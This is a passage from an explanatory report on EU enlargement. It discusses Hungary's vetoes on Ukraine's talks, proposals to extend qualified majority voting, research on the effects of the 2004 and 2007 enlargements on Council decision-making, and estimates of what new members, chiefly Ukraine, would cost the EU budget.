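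Hungary's new government still used the veto. It held up Ukraine's next two clusters until October, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026), and the last two for longer. On 20 November diplomats expected Hungary to withdraw its objections to those as well, according to Euronews' *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026). The change of government at the election turned a standing refusal into delays of weeks or months, which is a large improvement. But the voting rule is unchanged, so the next government that wants to obstruct, in Hungary or elsewhere, will have the same veto.

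### Should the EU extend majority voting?

Most Council decisions pass without a formal vote even where QMV applies, and supporters of QMV do not expect ministers to outvote each other constantly. The rule still affects negotiations because ministers can work out whether they would lose a vote. A minister who expects to lose has a reason to ask for a specific change and then join the majority, a habit Ehin calls "shadow voting". Under unanimity, the same minister can hold out for more, including something unrelated to the proposal, as Hungary did in 2022. Such tactics work only when a single state's agreement is indispensable, and under QMV the others can look for the missing votes elsewhere.

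The European Commission (2026), in a reply to Parliament in May, repeated its long-standing view that the Union should reconsider unanimity in certain key areas if it wants to act quickly. The Commission expects unanimity to be "even more difficult to reach in a larger Union". Supporters of majority voting also cite precedent. The Brussels Times' *Unlock the veto deadlock to secure Europe's enlargement* claims that a move towards majority voting preceded every earlier wave of enlargement, but Greece joined in 1981, before the first major reform of this kind.

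Large members can still obstruct decisions under qualified majority voting. Ehin gives two examples from Germany, which objected at the last minute in 2023 to phasing out combustion engines and unexpectedly abstained in 2024 on a law about companies' supply chains. Germany could not legally block either measure alone, but with almost a fifth of the EU's population, it needs few allies to do so.

Smaller members value the veto partly because it gives them as much voting power as the large ones. Under unanimity, each of the 27 states has a Banzhaf index of 3.7%, because any one of them can block a proposal. Under QMV, Malta's index is 1.7% and Germany's is 12.2%. Based on Kovács and colleagues' figures, only seven members are above 3.7%: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands. The other 20 would lose relative power under QMV, and all of them would have to agree to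 the switch.

Governments care about more than their relative power, however. *Voting in the European Union* draws on the sociologist James Coleman's distinction between the power to prevent a decision and the power to bring one about. A veto lets Malta block any decision, but Malta has almost no power to bring one about because the 26 other members have vetoes too. Countries that mostly want the Union to act, for instance against Russia, might gain from QMV even though Germany gained more. Those that mostly fear a particular decision, such as a common tax rule that would drive away foreign companies, have good reason to keep the veto.

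The other objections are about legitimacy. Voters especially expect to hold their own government responsible for decisions such as sending soldiers abroad and raising taxes, which is hard if that government was outvoted. An outvoted state may also carry out the decision halfheartedly. Nationalist critics are blunter. The European Conservative's *EU Commission Pushes for Massive Power Grab Ahead of EU Enlargement* accuses the Commission of using enlargement as a pretext to centralise power and "crush sovereignty". The word "pretext" is hard to sustain, because the problem with unanimity was already visible with 27 members. But most proposals to extend QMV would bind today's members as well as the newcomers.

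Large and small member states are on both sides of the debate over extending QMV. In May 2023 Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain formed a group to promote QMV in foreign policy, and Luxembourg and Slovenia are among the smallest members. The Hungarian and Polish governments of the time opposed the idea. Ireland and Malta have defended the veto on tax. Duff names Austria among those resisting internal reform. Ehin finds more broadly that many small and newer members fear being outvoted on matters of vital interest, and that no consensus for change in foreign policy is in sight.

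There are several possible compromises. In October 2026 the Commission proposed moving sanctions, human rights, measures against tax fraud and other subjects to QMV, according to the Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026). The Commission paired this with two protections. An "emergency brake" would let a government refer a matter of essential national interest to the leaders. The existing Ioannina mechanism lets a group of states slightly too small to block a decision ask for more time to find a compromise. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Enlargement* describes a narrower step, applying QMV only to parts of the process for listing people and companies under sanctions.

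Ehin thinks large members will have to offer more than this, perhaps by redefining the majority. The Group of Twelve, experts convened by France and Germany, suggested requiring 60% of states and 60% of the population, along with a "sovereignty safety net" for vital interests. The European Commission points out that redefining the majority would require treaty change. A passerelle clause can move a subject to QMV without treaty change, but Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that all governments must agree to use it.

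### Majority voting inside the accession talks

A separate proposal would keep the current voting rules for foreign policy and tax and apply qualified majority voting (QMV) only to the intermediate steps of accession, such as opening clusters and closing chapters. It would remove up to 39 of the more than 40 points at which one government can block a candidate. Decisions to start talks and to admit the country would still require unanimity.

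This is legally simpler than the wider reform because the treaties require unanimity only at the beginning and end of the procedure. IEP Berlin's *A Europe that Acts* (2026), by Zoran Nechev and Nikola Dimitrov, a former foreign minister of North Macedonia, argues that governments could change the voting rule for the steps in between by revising each candidate's negotiating framework or the common method behind the frameworks. Governments have already accepted majority voting on how to respond when a candidate backslides. Montenegro's framework provides for qualified majority voting (QMV) in such cases, and Moldova's goes further with reverse QMV, under which a Commission proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it. Nechev and Dimitrov want majority voting to apply when a candidate does well too.

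They compare four versions:

| Version | Steps that move to a majority vote | Votes needed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Full QMV | Opening clusters, closing chapters, setting benchmarks | 15 states with 65% of the population |
| "Consensus-like" | The same | 20 states, but any four can block |
| "Dutch" | The same, except closing chapters on fundamentals | 20 states with 65% of the population |
| "QMV Lite" | Opening clusters and setting opening benchmarks | 15 states with 65% of the population |

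The model is called Dutch because the Netherlands is strict about courts and basic rights, but the Dutch government has not endorsed it. QMV Lite follows an unpublished paper by Germany and Slovenia. In the second version, the four-state rule seems to make the 20-state threshold redundant, because if any four states can block a decision, at least 24 have to agree.

IEP Berlin tests the four versions of the voting rule on Hungary's refusal to open Ukraine's first cluster. With 26 states in favour, representing 97.9% of the EU's population, the decision passes under all four. The results differ when a few governments object together. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta together have less than 3% of the population, yet they could block every step under the consensus-like version and none under full QMV.

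In BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, Nikolaos Tzifakis proposes voting rules that vary by subject. For the internal market, competitiveness and the green agenda, where the Council mostly checks whether a candidate has adopted existing law, the Commission's recommendation would stand unless a qualified majority rejected it within 90 days. Decisions on farming, regional funds and the budget, which involve real bargaining, would need the support of 72% of states representing 65% of the population. The same majority would apply to fundamentals, external relations and bilateral issues, but any government could use an emergency brake to send these matters to the European Council, which decides by consensus.

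Tzifakis's plan would probably be easier to agree on than full QMV, but the brake covers the subjects that have caused most of the trouble. Hungary's complaint about minority rights in Ukraine belongs under fundamentals, and Bulgaria's quarrel with North Macedonia over history and identity could come up there or under bilateral issues. Both governments could still have insisted on their demands, but they would have had to defend them in front of the other leaders and could no longer have blocked an unrelated chapter, such as transport or company law, to press them.

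According to Nechev and Dimitrov, opponents have two main worries. Some governments do not want a majority to push through a candidate they consider unready, while others want to keep their leverage over a neighbour. Berta López Domènech of the European Policy Centre, quoted in *Reforma odlučivanja u EU mogla bi smanjiti blokade* (2026) by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, gives as examples Bulgaria's dispute with North Macedonia, Croatia's with Montenegro and Hungary's with Ukraine.

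Nechev and Dimitrov reply that a reasonable concern would attract enough allies to stop a qualified majority. This may be optimistic, because a small country would need 12 others, or several large ones, and they might sympathise without wanting to delay an enlargement they consider urgent. The better reply is that every government would keep its final say, since it could still refuse the accession treaty and its parliament could refuse to ratify. This also limits what the reform can achieve, because a government that will not drop its dispute could let a candidate spend years closing chapters and then reject it. López Domènech says that QMV is no "magic solution", because the main obstacles to enlargement are political. But QMV would also stop the first countries to join from holding up the talks of countries still waiting.

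The European Parliament has called for an end to unanimity at the intermediate stages of accession talks. When the Commission took up the proposal on 6 October 2026, DTT-NET's *EU Commission picks up old idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and EP* (2026) named Germany, France and Slovenia as earlier supporters. Accounts of its scope differ a little. The Albanian Daily News mentions "certain interim decisions", including the opening of clusters, while SkopjeDiem's *EC Proposes Qualified Majority for Cluster Talks* (2026) reports that Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, wants qualified majority voting for both opening and closing chapters.

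The leaders discussed enlargement and reform nine days later. Their conclusions didn't indicate a change of approach, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026). Adopting QMV for these steps would require a unanimous decision. Until then, each of the 27 governments can still block a candidate at every cluster and chapter.

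## What the enlargements of 2004 and 2007 did to EU decision-making

Before ten states joined the EU in May 2004, researchers calculated how much harder it would become to form a majority in the Council, and some expected deadlock. Bulgaria and Romania followed in January 2007, so the Union went from 15 members to 27 in under three years. It had only partly reformed by then, which makes these enlargements the best test so far of the fear that a larger Union would be unable to make decisions.

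### What had changed before they joined

Governments worked on the preparations for more than a decade, as De Witte (2019), in *Constitutional Challenges of the Enlargement*, recounts:

- **1997.** The Treaty of Amsterdam let groups of members go ahead without the rest and created a procedure against members that breach EU values. Governments could not agree on three linked questions: the size of the Commission, the weight of each state's vote in the Council, and which subjects to move from unanimity to majority voting.
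- **December 2000.** At Nice they reached a compromise on all three. They declared that ratifying it would complete "the institutional changes necessary for the accession of new Member States".
- **2002–03.** A Convention on the Future of the Union nevertheless drafted a much more ambitious constitution.
- **May 2004.** Ten states joined. They had sat in the Council as observers for a year, according to CVCE's *The accession of the 10 new Member States*. The Nice voting weights took effect that November.
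- **2005.** French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution.
- **January 2007.** Bulgaria and Romania joined.
- **December 2009.** The Treaty of Lisbon, which kept most of the constitution's institutional reforms, came into force. Its new majority rule applied only from November 2014.

The new member states therefore joined under rules that governments had called sufficient in 2000 and had begun to replace little more than a year later. Successive treaties had extended majority voting to most single-market and social legislation and made Parliament a co-legislator in those areas. Governments had kept unanimity in foreign policy and much of justice and home affairs. De Witte considers the continued need for unanimity the most obvious gap in the preparations for enlargement.

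### What researchers expected

*Gridlock after Enlargement?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2009) reviews the main forecasts. One, by Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén, used the "passage probability", the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. They put it at 7.8% for 15 members, and expected 3.6% for 25 members under the Nice rules and 2.1% for 27. They wrote that those rules "cripple the EU's ability to act". If the number of laws passed had followed this probability, 27 members would have passed just over a quarter as many as 15.

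Other forecasts came from veto player theory, in which a law changes only if everyone whose consent it needs prefers the new version. Hertz and Leuffen simulated this by scattering governments along a line from 0 to 100, drawing an existing policy and a Commission proposal at random, and checking whether enough governments preferred the proposal. On this theory, the variety of members matters more than their number. Under unanimity, going from 15 members to 25 lowered the share of proposals that passed by at most 3 percentage points if the newcomers were no more diverse than the old members. If the newcomers moderately widened the spread of opinion, the share fell by about 8 points.

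### How many laws, and how fast

The EU kept passing laws after the 2004 enlargement. *Old Rules, New Game* (De Clerck-Sachsse and Hagemann, 2007) examines all the legislation the Council adopted in the 32 months before the enlargement and the 32 months after it. Output dropped at once but had almost recovered by the end of 2006, according to Leonard's summary in *How the EU wheels kept on turning* (2007).

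Part of the drop was only apparent, because the old members had rushed to finish business before the newcomers could vote. Settembri (2007) reports in *The surgery succeeded. Has the patient died?* that they adopted 85% as many acts in the first four months of 2004 as in the whole of 2003. Hertz and Leuffen's estimates imply that output in the last month before entry was about four times its normal level. *Business as usual* (2008) also attributes the short-term swings to the old members' anticipation of enlargement and finds no lasting gridlock.

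In the longest comparison, *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity* (2017), Toshkov counted the acts that the Council adopted, alone or with Parliament, in four five-year periods. The research was part of MAXCAP, an EU-funded project on integration capacity, which published an earlier version as *The Effects of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity* (2015).

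| Period (July to June) | Directives | Regulations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | 247 | 1,275 | 856 |
| 1999–2004 | 276 | 827 | 1,131 |
| 2004–2009 | 220 | 854 | 1,340 |
| 2009–2014 | 206 | 876 | 1,815 |

Toshkov concludes from these figures that enlargement did not cause a major fall in output. Regulations, which apply directly in every member state, became rarer, but the decline came five years too early for enlargement to be the cause. The total rose after 2004 only because the EU adopted more decisions, most of which are administrative acts with a limited reach. Directives, which set goals that each state must write into its own law, fell by a fifth between the second period and the third. This might reflect difficulty in passing laws, but the Commission was also trying to legislate less in those years.

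Hertz and Leuffen looked for a smaller effect in 13,567 acts from January 1976 to September 2008. They estimated how monthly output varied with the number of members, controlling for treaty changes, the number of Commission proposals, the time of year and a long-term trend. Each additional member was associated with about 2% fewer acts, or roughly 22% fewer for twelve new members. The result is fragile, because it disappears when the long-term trend is left out. The passage probability did not explain total output, although it did better for farm legislation.

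In fisheries, the kind of member state affected lawmaking more than the number of members did. The EU passed more fisheries laws as the number of states that favoured their fishing industries, such as Spain and Portugal, increased. A new member can evidently make laws easier to pass if it supports them.

Researchers disagree more about speed. Toshkov measured how long proposals remained pending under the procedure, then called codecision, in which the Council and Parliament legislate together. Proposals made before and after May 2004 took about equally long overall, but directives became faster. More than 60% of the later directives passed within two years, compared with slightly under half of the earlier ones.

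Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that a larger membership slows lawmaking. They used every directive, regulation and decision that the Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006 to estimate how various factors change the chance that a pending proposal passes at any given moment. Golub, in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, used the same type of method and found that earlier enlargements had sped up the passage of the most important laws, while extreme differences between governments had slowed it.

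These results conflict less than they seem to. Golub's data end before the eastern enlargement, and Hertz and Leuffen's include less than three years of it, so both mostly describe earlier rounds. Toshkov covers many more years after 2004 but compares raw durations, and the Council and Parliament had meanwhile come to settle far more laws at the first of codecision's three possible readings, which saves time. Settembri compared 2003 with the year from July 2005 and found that the share of first-reading deals rose from 30% to 65%, yet codecision took 23% longer on average. Enlargement may well have slowed negotiations, and first-reading deals may later have made up the lost time.

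### Who opposed whom

Toshkov found little evidence that the new members voted as a bloc in the Council between January 2007 and December 2015, though many people had expected them to. At least one government voted against or abstained on 382 matters, and more than one did so on 179 of them. When Toshkov linked countries that had dissented together, nearly every country had a varied set of partners, and the central and eastern Europeans formed a fairly separate group only on the environment. Another technique grouped Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cyprus with Spain, Portugal, Italy, Ireland and Greece, which looks more like a divide between Europe's core and its periphery than between East and West. The United Kingdom stood furthest from everyone else.

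Votes are an imperfect guide to what governments want, because a minister may vote against a law mainly to impress voters at home. Toshkov therefore also used a survey in which experts placed each government's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The twelve newcomers broadly agreed with one another on 79 of the 115 issues with enough data, but the final outcome was close to their position on only about half of those 79. When they all wanted to keep an existing policy, they lost in 15 of 28 cases.

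Toshkov cites other researchers who found more of a divide. Mikko Mattila's 2009 study of Council votes found a new split related to enlargement, and Robert Thomson's work on policy positions found an East–West dimension on a small share of issues. Plechanovová's *The EU Council enlarged* (2011) found that coalitions still formed much as they had before enlargement, although governments contested more decisions openly. *After enlargement* compared recorded votes in the European Parliament up to December 2006 with those of the previous term and found that party cohesion and coalitions between parties had stayed stable.

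De Clerck-Sachsse and Hagemann, whose data end in 2006, found no rise in officially recorded disagreement, but they did find that governments increasingly filed a formal statement of dissent instead of voting no. A count of votes misses these statements, so it can stay level while disagreement grows. Open dissent was never common. Van Aken (2012), in *Explicit Decision-making in the EU Council 1995-2010*, cites earlier research that found it on 20–25% of acts, concentrated in a few policy areas.

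### How the Council coped

The larger Council kept up its output partly by working differently. According to Leonard's summary, meetings became longer and more formal, with ministers reading out prepared statements, and the Commission, the Council's staff and the Council presidency did more to broker deals. The old members became less willing to press a national point when they were clearly in a minority.

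Settembri, who examined 934 acts, argued that this had drawbacks. Ministers discussed legislation less, leaving more of it to diplomats. The share of major acts passed without any discussion among ministers rose from 3.7% before enlargement to 22.5% afterwards. The number of acts of major or average importance also fell by about a third, while minor ones became more common.

The way Settembri measured importance weakens this last finding. An act scored a point for each of five features:

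1. The commissioners approved the proposal at a meeting, rather than in writing.
2. Ministers discussed it at least once.
3. A parliamentary committee other than the one in charge gave an opinion on it.
4. It rested directly on a treaty article.
5. It did not amend or implement an older law.

Acts with four or five points counted as major. But the first three features measure how much attention the institutions gave an act, and all three institutions were cutting discussion to cope with their new size. An act of the same importance would have scored lower in 2006 than in 2003, so Settembri may partly have counted the same change twice.

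The average legislative act also became 15% longer, and major acts 83% longer. The growth was in acts subject to majority voting, not in those requiring unanimity. Settembri attributes the extra length to the need to accommodate more interests, and also sees it as a brake on integration, on the theory that governments write long laws to limit the Commission's discretion. The first interpretation is plausible, but the second is doubtful because national governments carry out most EU law, and a detailed directive leaves those governments less freedom. The averages also cover a single year, so a few very long laws could have skewed them.

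### Unanimity, and the proposals nobody made

Majority voting largely explains why EU lawmaking did not slow more after the enlargements. In Settembri's data, legislative acts that the Council adopted by qualified majority fell by 11%, from 203 to 181. Those it adopted by unanimity fell by a third, from 63 to 42, and the major acts among them fell from 19 to 5. Leonard likewise names external relations and justice and home affairs, where unanimity was still common, as the fields that had suffered most.

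Simple models of the veto would predict this, but the figures exaggerate the effect. In January 2005 governments moved most measures on asylum and border control to majority voting, which reduced the number of acts that needed unanimity. The Council also adopted more foreign-policy acts after enlargement than before, though the count does not distinguish ambitious acts from trivial ones.

None of these studies can show which proposals the Commission chose not to make. If it can foresee that a proposal will fail, it has little reason to make it, so a paralysed Union might show a normal success rate for fewer or less ambitious proposals. As Toshkov acknowledges, counting adopted laws helps only if the number of problems that call for EU action stays the same. Nobody can measure that number, but the financial crisis alone must have increased it after 2008.

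The studies also cannot separate the effects of enlargement from those of other changes. A new Parliament and a new Commission took office within months of the ten accessions, and the Lisbon Treaty changed decision-making procedures five years later. Toshkov is therefore confident only that enlargement did no major damage.

Governments may also disobey a law after it passes. In September 2015 the Council outvoted several eastern members to approve the relocation of 120,000 refugees. By the measures above, majority voting succeeded, but Czechia, Hungary and Poland failed to take their share, and in 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that they had broken EU law.

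### Does widening lead to deepening?

Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014) argue in *Wider and deeper?* that enlargement can strengthen integration, but that its effect depends on what a new member wants compared with the existing ones. Admitting a "laggard", a state that wants less integration than they do, may cause gridlock in the short term, but the gridlock can push governments to change the institutions in ways that make deeper integration possible.

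Some invented numbers show how this could work:

1. Each government has a preferred level of integration between 0 and 10. The most reluctant existing member is at 4, so under unanimity the Union cannot go much beyond 4.
2. A newcomer at 6 makes no difference, because the member at 4 still sets the limit.
3. A newcomer at 2 lowers the limit to 2, and further integration stops.
4. The other members now lose more from unanimity than they did before, so they have a stronger reason to give it up.
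5. If they adopt a majority rule under which a government at 5 casts the deciding vote, the larger Union can integrate further than the smaller one could.

The last step, changing the rule itself, is difficult because it requires unanimity, and the newcomer at 2 can refuse once it is a member. The mechanism works best if governments foresee the problem and reform before they admit anyone, or if they can offer the newcomer something in return for agreeing.

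The EU seems to have reformed its treaties more in anticipation of enlargement than in response to it. The prospect of enlargement helped to produce the treaties of Amsterdam and Nice. In 2002 and 2003, before the ten states had joined, the Convention wrote most of what became the Lisbon Treaty, so gridlock among 25 members cannot have inspired it. Enlargement may even have made the treaty harder to finish, since the Czech and Polish presidents held up its ratification in 2009.

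Nugent (2015), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, goes further and finds that every round of enlargement except the first helped improve the EU's ability to make decisions, by prompting treaty changes and other reforms. The timing is only weak evidence for this, because governments signed five major treaties between 1986 and 2007, so almost any enlargement in that period would have fallen close to one. No major treaty revision has followed Croatia's entry in 2013.

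Integration continued in the larger Union, often without the members that objected. The Amsterdam procedure that lets some members proceed without the rest, now called enhanced cooperation, owed much to the prospect of enlargement. Members first used it after Lisbon, for rules on international divorces. They used it again for a common patent, and the only countries to challenge this in court were Italy and Spain, both old members. During the euro crisis, 25 states signed a separate treaty on budget discipline. De Witte regards such treaties as a fallback because they weaken parliamentary and judicial control. The euro crisis and, later, worries about defence contributed more to these steps than the number of members did.

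Schneider (2014) points out in *Domestic Politics and the Widening-Deepening Trade-Off in the European Union* that enlargement is not the only source of disagreement. Member states' preferences also change whenever voters elect new governments, so widening does not necessarily obstruct cooperation, and the Union can become more divided even if it admits no new members.

### Backsliding after entry

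Elections can also turn a cooperative new member into an obstructive one. The debate before 2004 was largely about the numbers of seats, votes and commissioners. Much less of it was about the possibility that a state might meet the democratic conditions, join, and then undo some of its democratic reforms.

Governments had partly addressed this at Amsterdam by creating what is now the Article 7 procedure, but they left a large gap between the standards for candidates and those for members. De Witte notes that the EU examines a candidate's courts and democracy in detail, but after accession it had little besides a cumbersome procedure to enforce the same standards. The EU kept monitoring Bulgaria and Romania after they joined because it doubted that they were ready, but it set up no such scheme for Hungary, which it had judged ready in 2004.

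Democratic backsliding in the new member states emerged slowly. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2014) found no general decline of democracy there, but warned that EU institutions were "highly constrained" in punishing backsliding. EPC's *Keeping the Promise* later described backsliding from membership commitments as common, led by Hungary.

Hungary's democratic backsliding also became a problem for EU decision-making. Orbán returned to power six years after Hungary joined, and the vetoes of 2022 came twelve years later. Toshkov's data on laws end in 2014, and the data on votes end in 2015. A verdict at that point was bound to be more favourable than one in 2026, because the most disruptive new member had barely begun to use its veto on the largest questions. Enlargement did not cause Hungary's backsliding, and an old member could backslide too, but enlargement gave the Hungarian government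 a veto.

### How far 2004 is a guide to Ukraine

The experience of 2004 and 2007 is reassuring for legislation passed by majority vote. The twelve newcomers increased the number of members by 80% and the population by roughly a quarter, while going from 27 members to 36, including Ukraine, would add a third more members and about 15% more people. Forecasts that relied on voting arithmetic alone also proved far too pessimistic, which is a reason for caution with current tools such as Ehin's voting calculator.

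Some of the methods that saved time after 2004 will save less after another enlargement, because Council and Parliament already settle most laws at first reading and ministers already leave much of the work to diplomats. A Council of 36 would have to find other ways to save time or accept slower negotiations.

Ukraine also differs from the earlier entrants in ways that matter for particular policies. It has a very large farm sector, and the fisheries results suggest that a new member's interests can matter more than the increase in the number of members. On Russia, Ukraine would probably favour stronger EU action than many current members do. It would not be what Kelemen and colleagues call a laggard there, and its veto would rarely be the one that blocked a decision on sanctions.

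The studies cover unanimity least, and the evidence from before 2015 is thin and misleading. Hungary's record since then is more relevant, and it suggests that a candidate's politics when it joins are a poor guide to how it will use its veto six or eighteen years later.

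## What new members would cost the EU budget

The Commission's 2006 definition of integration capacity also requires the EU budget to keep paying for common policies after an enlargement. The nine applicants other than Türkiye all have average incomes well below the EU's, so together they would receive more from the budget than they contribute. How much more depends mostly on spending on farms and poorer regions.

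The current long-term budget (MFF) for 2021 to 2027 is €1,211 billion, or about 1.1% of EU GDP. The common agricultural policy (CAP) takes €379 billion of this, according to *The impact on the European Union of Ukraine’s potential future accession*, a 2024 report by Darvas, Dabrowski and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Cohesion policy, which pays for development mainly in poorer regions, takes another €393 billion.

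### Farm payments follow the land

The CAP has two "pillars". The first and larger one consists mostly of direct per-hectare payments to farmers, and the second funds rural development. The EU has no formula for dividing either among countries. Leaders bargain over the national totals when they agree the MFF, as *Adapting the EU budget to make it fit for the purpose of future enlargements* (Rubio, Alcidi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Pillar 1 totals roughly follow the amount of farmland, while pillar 2 tends to favour poorer countries.

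Countries that joined from 2004 onwards still get lower direct payments to farmers per hectare, on average, than older members, because they accepted lower rates when they entered. In 2020 EU leaders agreed that every country would get at least €215 per hectare by 2027.

A new member's farm funding would depend on its accession talks and the next budget deal. Analysts often assume it would get the same amount per hectare as the 13 countries that joined between 2004 and 2013. On that assumption, Ukraine would be the largest recipient, ahead of France, because it would have about a fifth of the enlarged Union's farmland.

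Limiting payments per farm would not reduce the total the EU sends Ukraine. Such a limit only changes how a country divides the money among its own farmers, as the agricultural economist Alan Matthews points out in CAP Reform's *Future enlargement and its impact on the CAP budget*. One proposal for lowering the cost of Ukraine's accession is a limit of €100,000 per farm, which a 500-hectare farm would reach at about €200 per hectare, according to UkrAgroConsult's *EU considers limiting farm subsidies for large holdings ahead of Ukraine’s accession*. Many Ukrainian farms are much larger than that.

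### Cohesion money follows relative income

Cohesion policy does have a formula, and it works roughly like this:

1. The EU compares each region's GDP per head, adjusted for prices, with the EU average. Regions below 75% are "less developed", those between 75% and 100% are "in transition", and the rest are "more developed". Poorer categories get more generous funding.
2. Unemployment, education and other indicators adjust the amounts. A separate Cohesion Fund goes to countries whose national income per head is below 90% of the average.
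3. A cap applies to each country's total. For the poorest, with less than 55% of average income, it is 2.3% of GDP.
4. A safety net stops any existing recipient from losing more than 24% compared with the previous seven years. Another limit keeps increases to a few per cent.

The 2.3% cap would apply to all nine applicants. Darvas and colleagues calculate that Ukraine would get €32 billion over seven years, instead of more than €170 billion without the cap. Because the cap depends on GDP, it restricts funding most for the poorest countries. Rubio and colleagues estimate that Ukraine would get €111 a year per person, compared with €279 in the 13 newer members, even though the policy is meant to help poor regions. They suggest raising the cap for new members, perhaps to 4%.

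Poor entrants also lower the EU's average GDP per head, so existing regions look richer by comparison without earning any more (the "statistical effect"). Rubio and colleagues estimate that admitting the six Western Balkan countries in 2030 would lower the average by 2.75%. A region at 74% of the old average would then be at 76% of the new one (74 ÷ 0.9725). It would move from "less developed" to "in transition" and lose funding.

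Nine new members would receive €61 billion in cohesion funding over seven years, according to Bruegel's *What enlargement could imply for the European Union's budget* (2024). Existing members would receive €32 billion less, so total cohesion spending would grow by only 7%. Italy and Spain would each lose almost €9 billion, Portugal €4 billion, and Hungary and Romania about €2 billion each.

Rubio and colleagues find larger losses of 24% for each of 15 countries, including Poland, which loses nothing in Bruegel's calculation because the GDP cap already limits its funding. Newer data probably explains part of the difference. Rubio and colleagues also project that 12 countries, including Poland and Italy, would lose 24% in 2028–2034 even without enlargement, because their economies have grown. Governments could easily blame enlargement for these cuts.

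### A worked example: Ukraine's farmland

The figures in Rubio and colleagues' study imply that Ukraine has about 41 million hectares of farmland and would get an average of €216 per hectare each year from the two pillars together:

41 million × €216 = €8.9 billion a year, or €62 billion over seven years.

Not all of that land would qualify. In the 13 newer members, the potentially eligible area is about 11% smaller than the area farmers use. If the same were true of Ukraine, it would have 36.5 million eligible hectares, which at €243 each gives the same total.

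The payment is fairly low because the study keeps pillar 1 at its present size in real terms, which would cut existing members' farm funding by 15% on average. If the EU kept their payments unchanged and gave Ukraine the newer members' full rate, Ukraine would get about €12.1 billion a year on Darvas and colleagues' figures, or roughly €295 for each of the 41 million hectares.

The countries that joined in 2004 did not receive full direct payments immediately. The Commission planned to start them at 25% of the normal rate, Just Food reported. The share later reached 40% and then rose by ten percentage points a year to 100% in 2013. In Rubio and colleagues' simulation, about 73% of the new members' farm money belongs to pillar 1, which funds direct payments. If that share applied to Ukraine and it got the same schedule, €6.5 billion of its €8.9 billion would be phased in, and the €2.4 billion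 for rural development would arrive in full from the start.

| Year of membership | Share of pillar 1 paid | Ukraine's total farm money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | €4.0 billion |
| 2 | 30% | €4.4 billion |
| 3 | 35% | €4.7 billion |
| 4 | 40% | €5.0 billion |
| 5 | 50% | €5.7 billion |
| 6 | 60% | €6.3 billion |
| 7 | 70% | €7.0 billion |
| 10 | 100% | €8.9 billion |

The first seven years would cost €37 billion instead of €62 billion, a saving of about 40%. There would be no saving from the tenth year on.

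New members may not accept a slow schedule for long. Matthews (2024), in *Adjusting the CAP for new EU members*, recalls that Spain and Portugal took Margaret Thatcher's advice to join first and fight for better terms from inside, and then negotiated shorter transition periods for olive oil, wine, fruit and vegetables.

The EU could not phase in farm payments much more slowly without leaving Ukraine worse off than before it joined. The Ukraine Facility, an EU aid programme, provides grants averaging €4.25 billion a year from 2024 to 2027. As a member, Ukraine would get about €4.0 billion a year in cohesion money and pay €2.7 billion into the EU budget, a net gain of only €1.3 billion without farm payments. The €4.0 billion in farm payments shown for the first year in the table would raise that gain to €5.3 billion, not much more than Ukraine gets now.

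### Why the published estimates differ

In October 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on an unpublished paper by officials in the Council's secretariat. The paper estimated that Ukraine, as a member, would be entitled to €186 billion over seven years, including €96.5 billion for farming. If the EU spread its present farm budget over Ukraine's land as well, payments to existing recipients would fall by 20.3% per hectare, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine could be entitled to EUR 186B after accession to EU*.

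Researchers at the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin replied two months later with a much lower estimate. In *What does it cost?*, Lindner, Nguyen and Hansum (2023) calculated that Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkan countries except Kosovo would together add €19 billion a year to EU spending, including €13.2 billion for Ukraine. After subtracting Ukraine's own contributions, its net gain would be €11.4 billion.

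The table shows these estimates with the later ones. An asterisk marks a share of GDP calculated from the budget figures in the studies.

| Estimate | Countries | Period and data | Rules assumed | Cost per year | Share of EU GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council secretariat | Ukraine | 2021–27 | Existing rules extrapolated, method unpublished | €27 billion, apparently before Ukraine's contributions | 0.17%* |
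| Lindner and colleagues | Ukraine | 2021–27 rules, 2021 data | Existing caps, no phase-in | €11.4 billion net | 0.08%* |
| Darvas and colleagues | Ukraine | 2021–27, projections from 2020 | Existing caps, no phase-in | €19.6 billion net | 0.13% |
| Bruegel | Nine | 2021–27, projections from 2020 | Existing caps, no phase-in | €26 billion net | 0.17% |
| Rubio and colleagues | Nine | 2021–27 | Pillar 1 frozen in real terms, no phase-in | €14.7 billion net | 0.08%* |

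Bruegel also gives a seven-year total of €170 billion for the nine countries. That averages about €24 billion a year, but the share of GDP fits the higher figure.

The estimates for Ukraine differ partly because they are based on different amounts of land. Lindner and colleagues left out territory that the Ukrainian government did not control in 2021 and predicted the payment per hectare from national income. Darvas and colleagues assumed that Ukraine would recover all its territory and suffer no lasting loss of people or output. When they instead reduced Ukraine's farmland, population and GDP by 20%, their seven-year total fell from €137 billion to €110 billion.

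Farm spending accounts for little of the gap between the leaked paper and Darvas and colleagues' study, since the two farm figures differ by only about €12 billion over seven years. The leaked paper's figure for all other spending is almost €90 billion, compared with €39 billion in the study. A looser application of the GDP cap might explain the larger figure, but nobody outside the Council can check this.

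Darvas and colleagues' total is itself too high, because it seems to count some money twice. They calculate it as follows:

1. Ukraine would receive €124 billion over seven years. Administration would cost €4 billion more and the EU would save €2 billion in foreign aid, so extra spending comes to €126 billion.
2. Ukraine would pay in €14 billion, which leaves €112 billion.
3. Existing members would lose €24 billion in cohesion money through the statistical effect. The authors add this, for a total of €137 billion after rounding.

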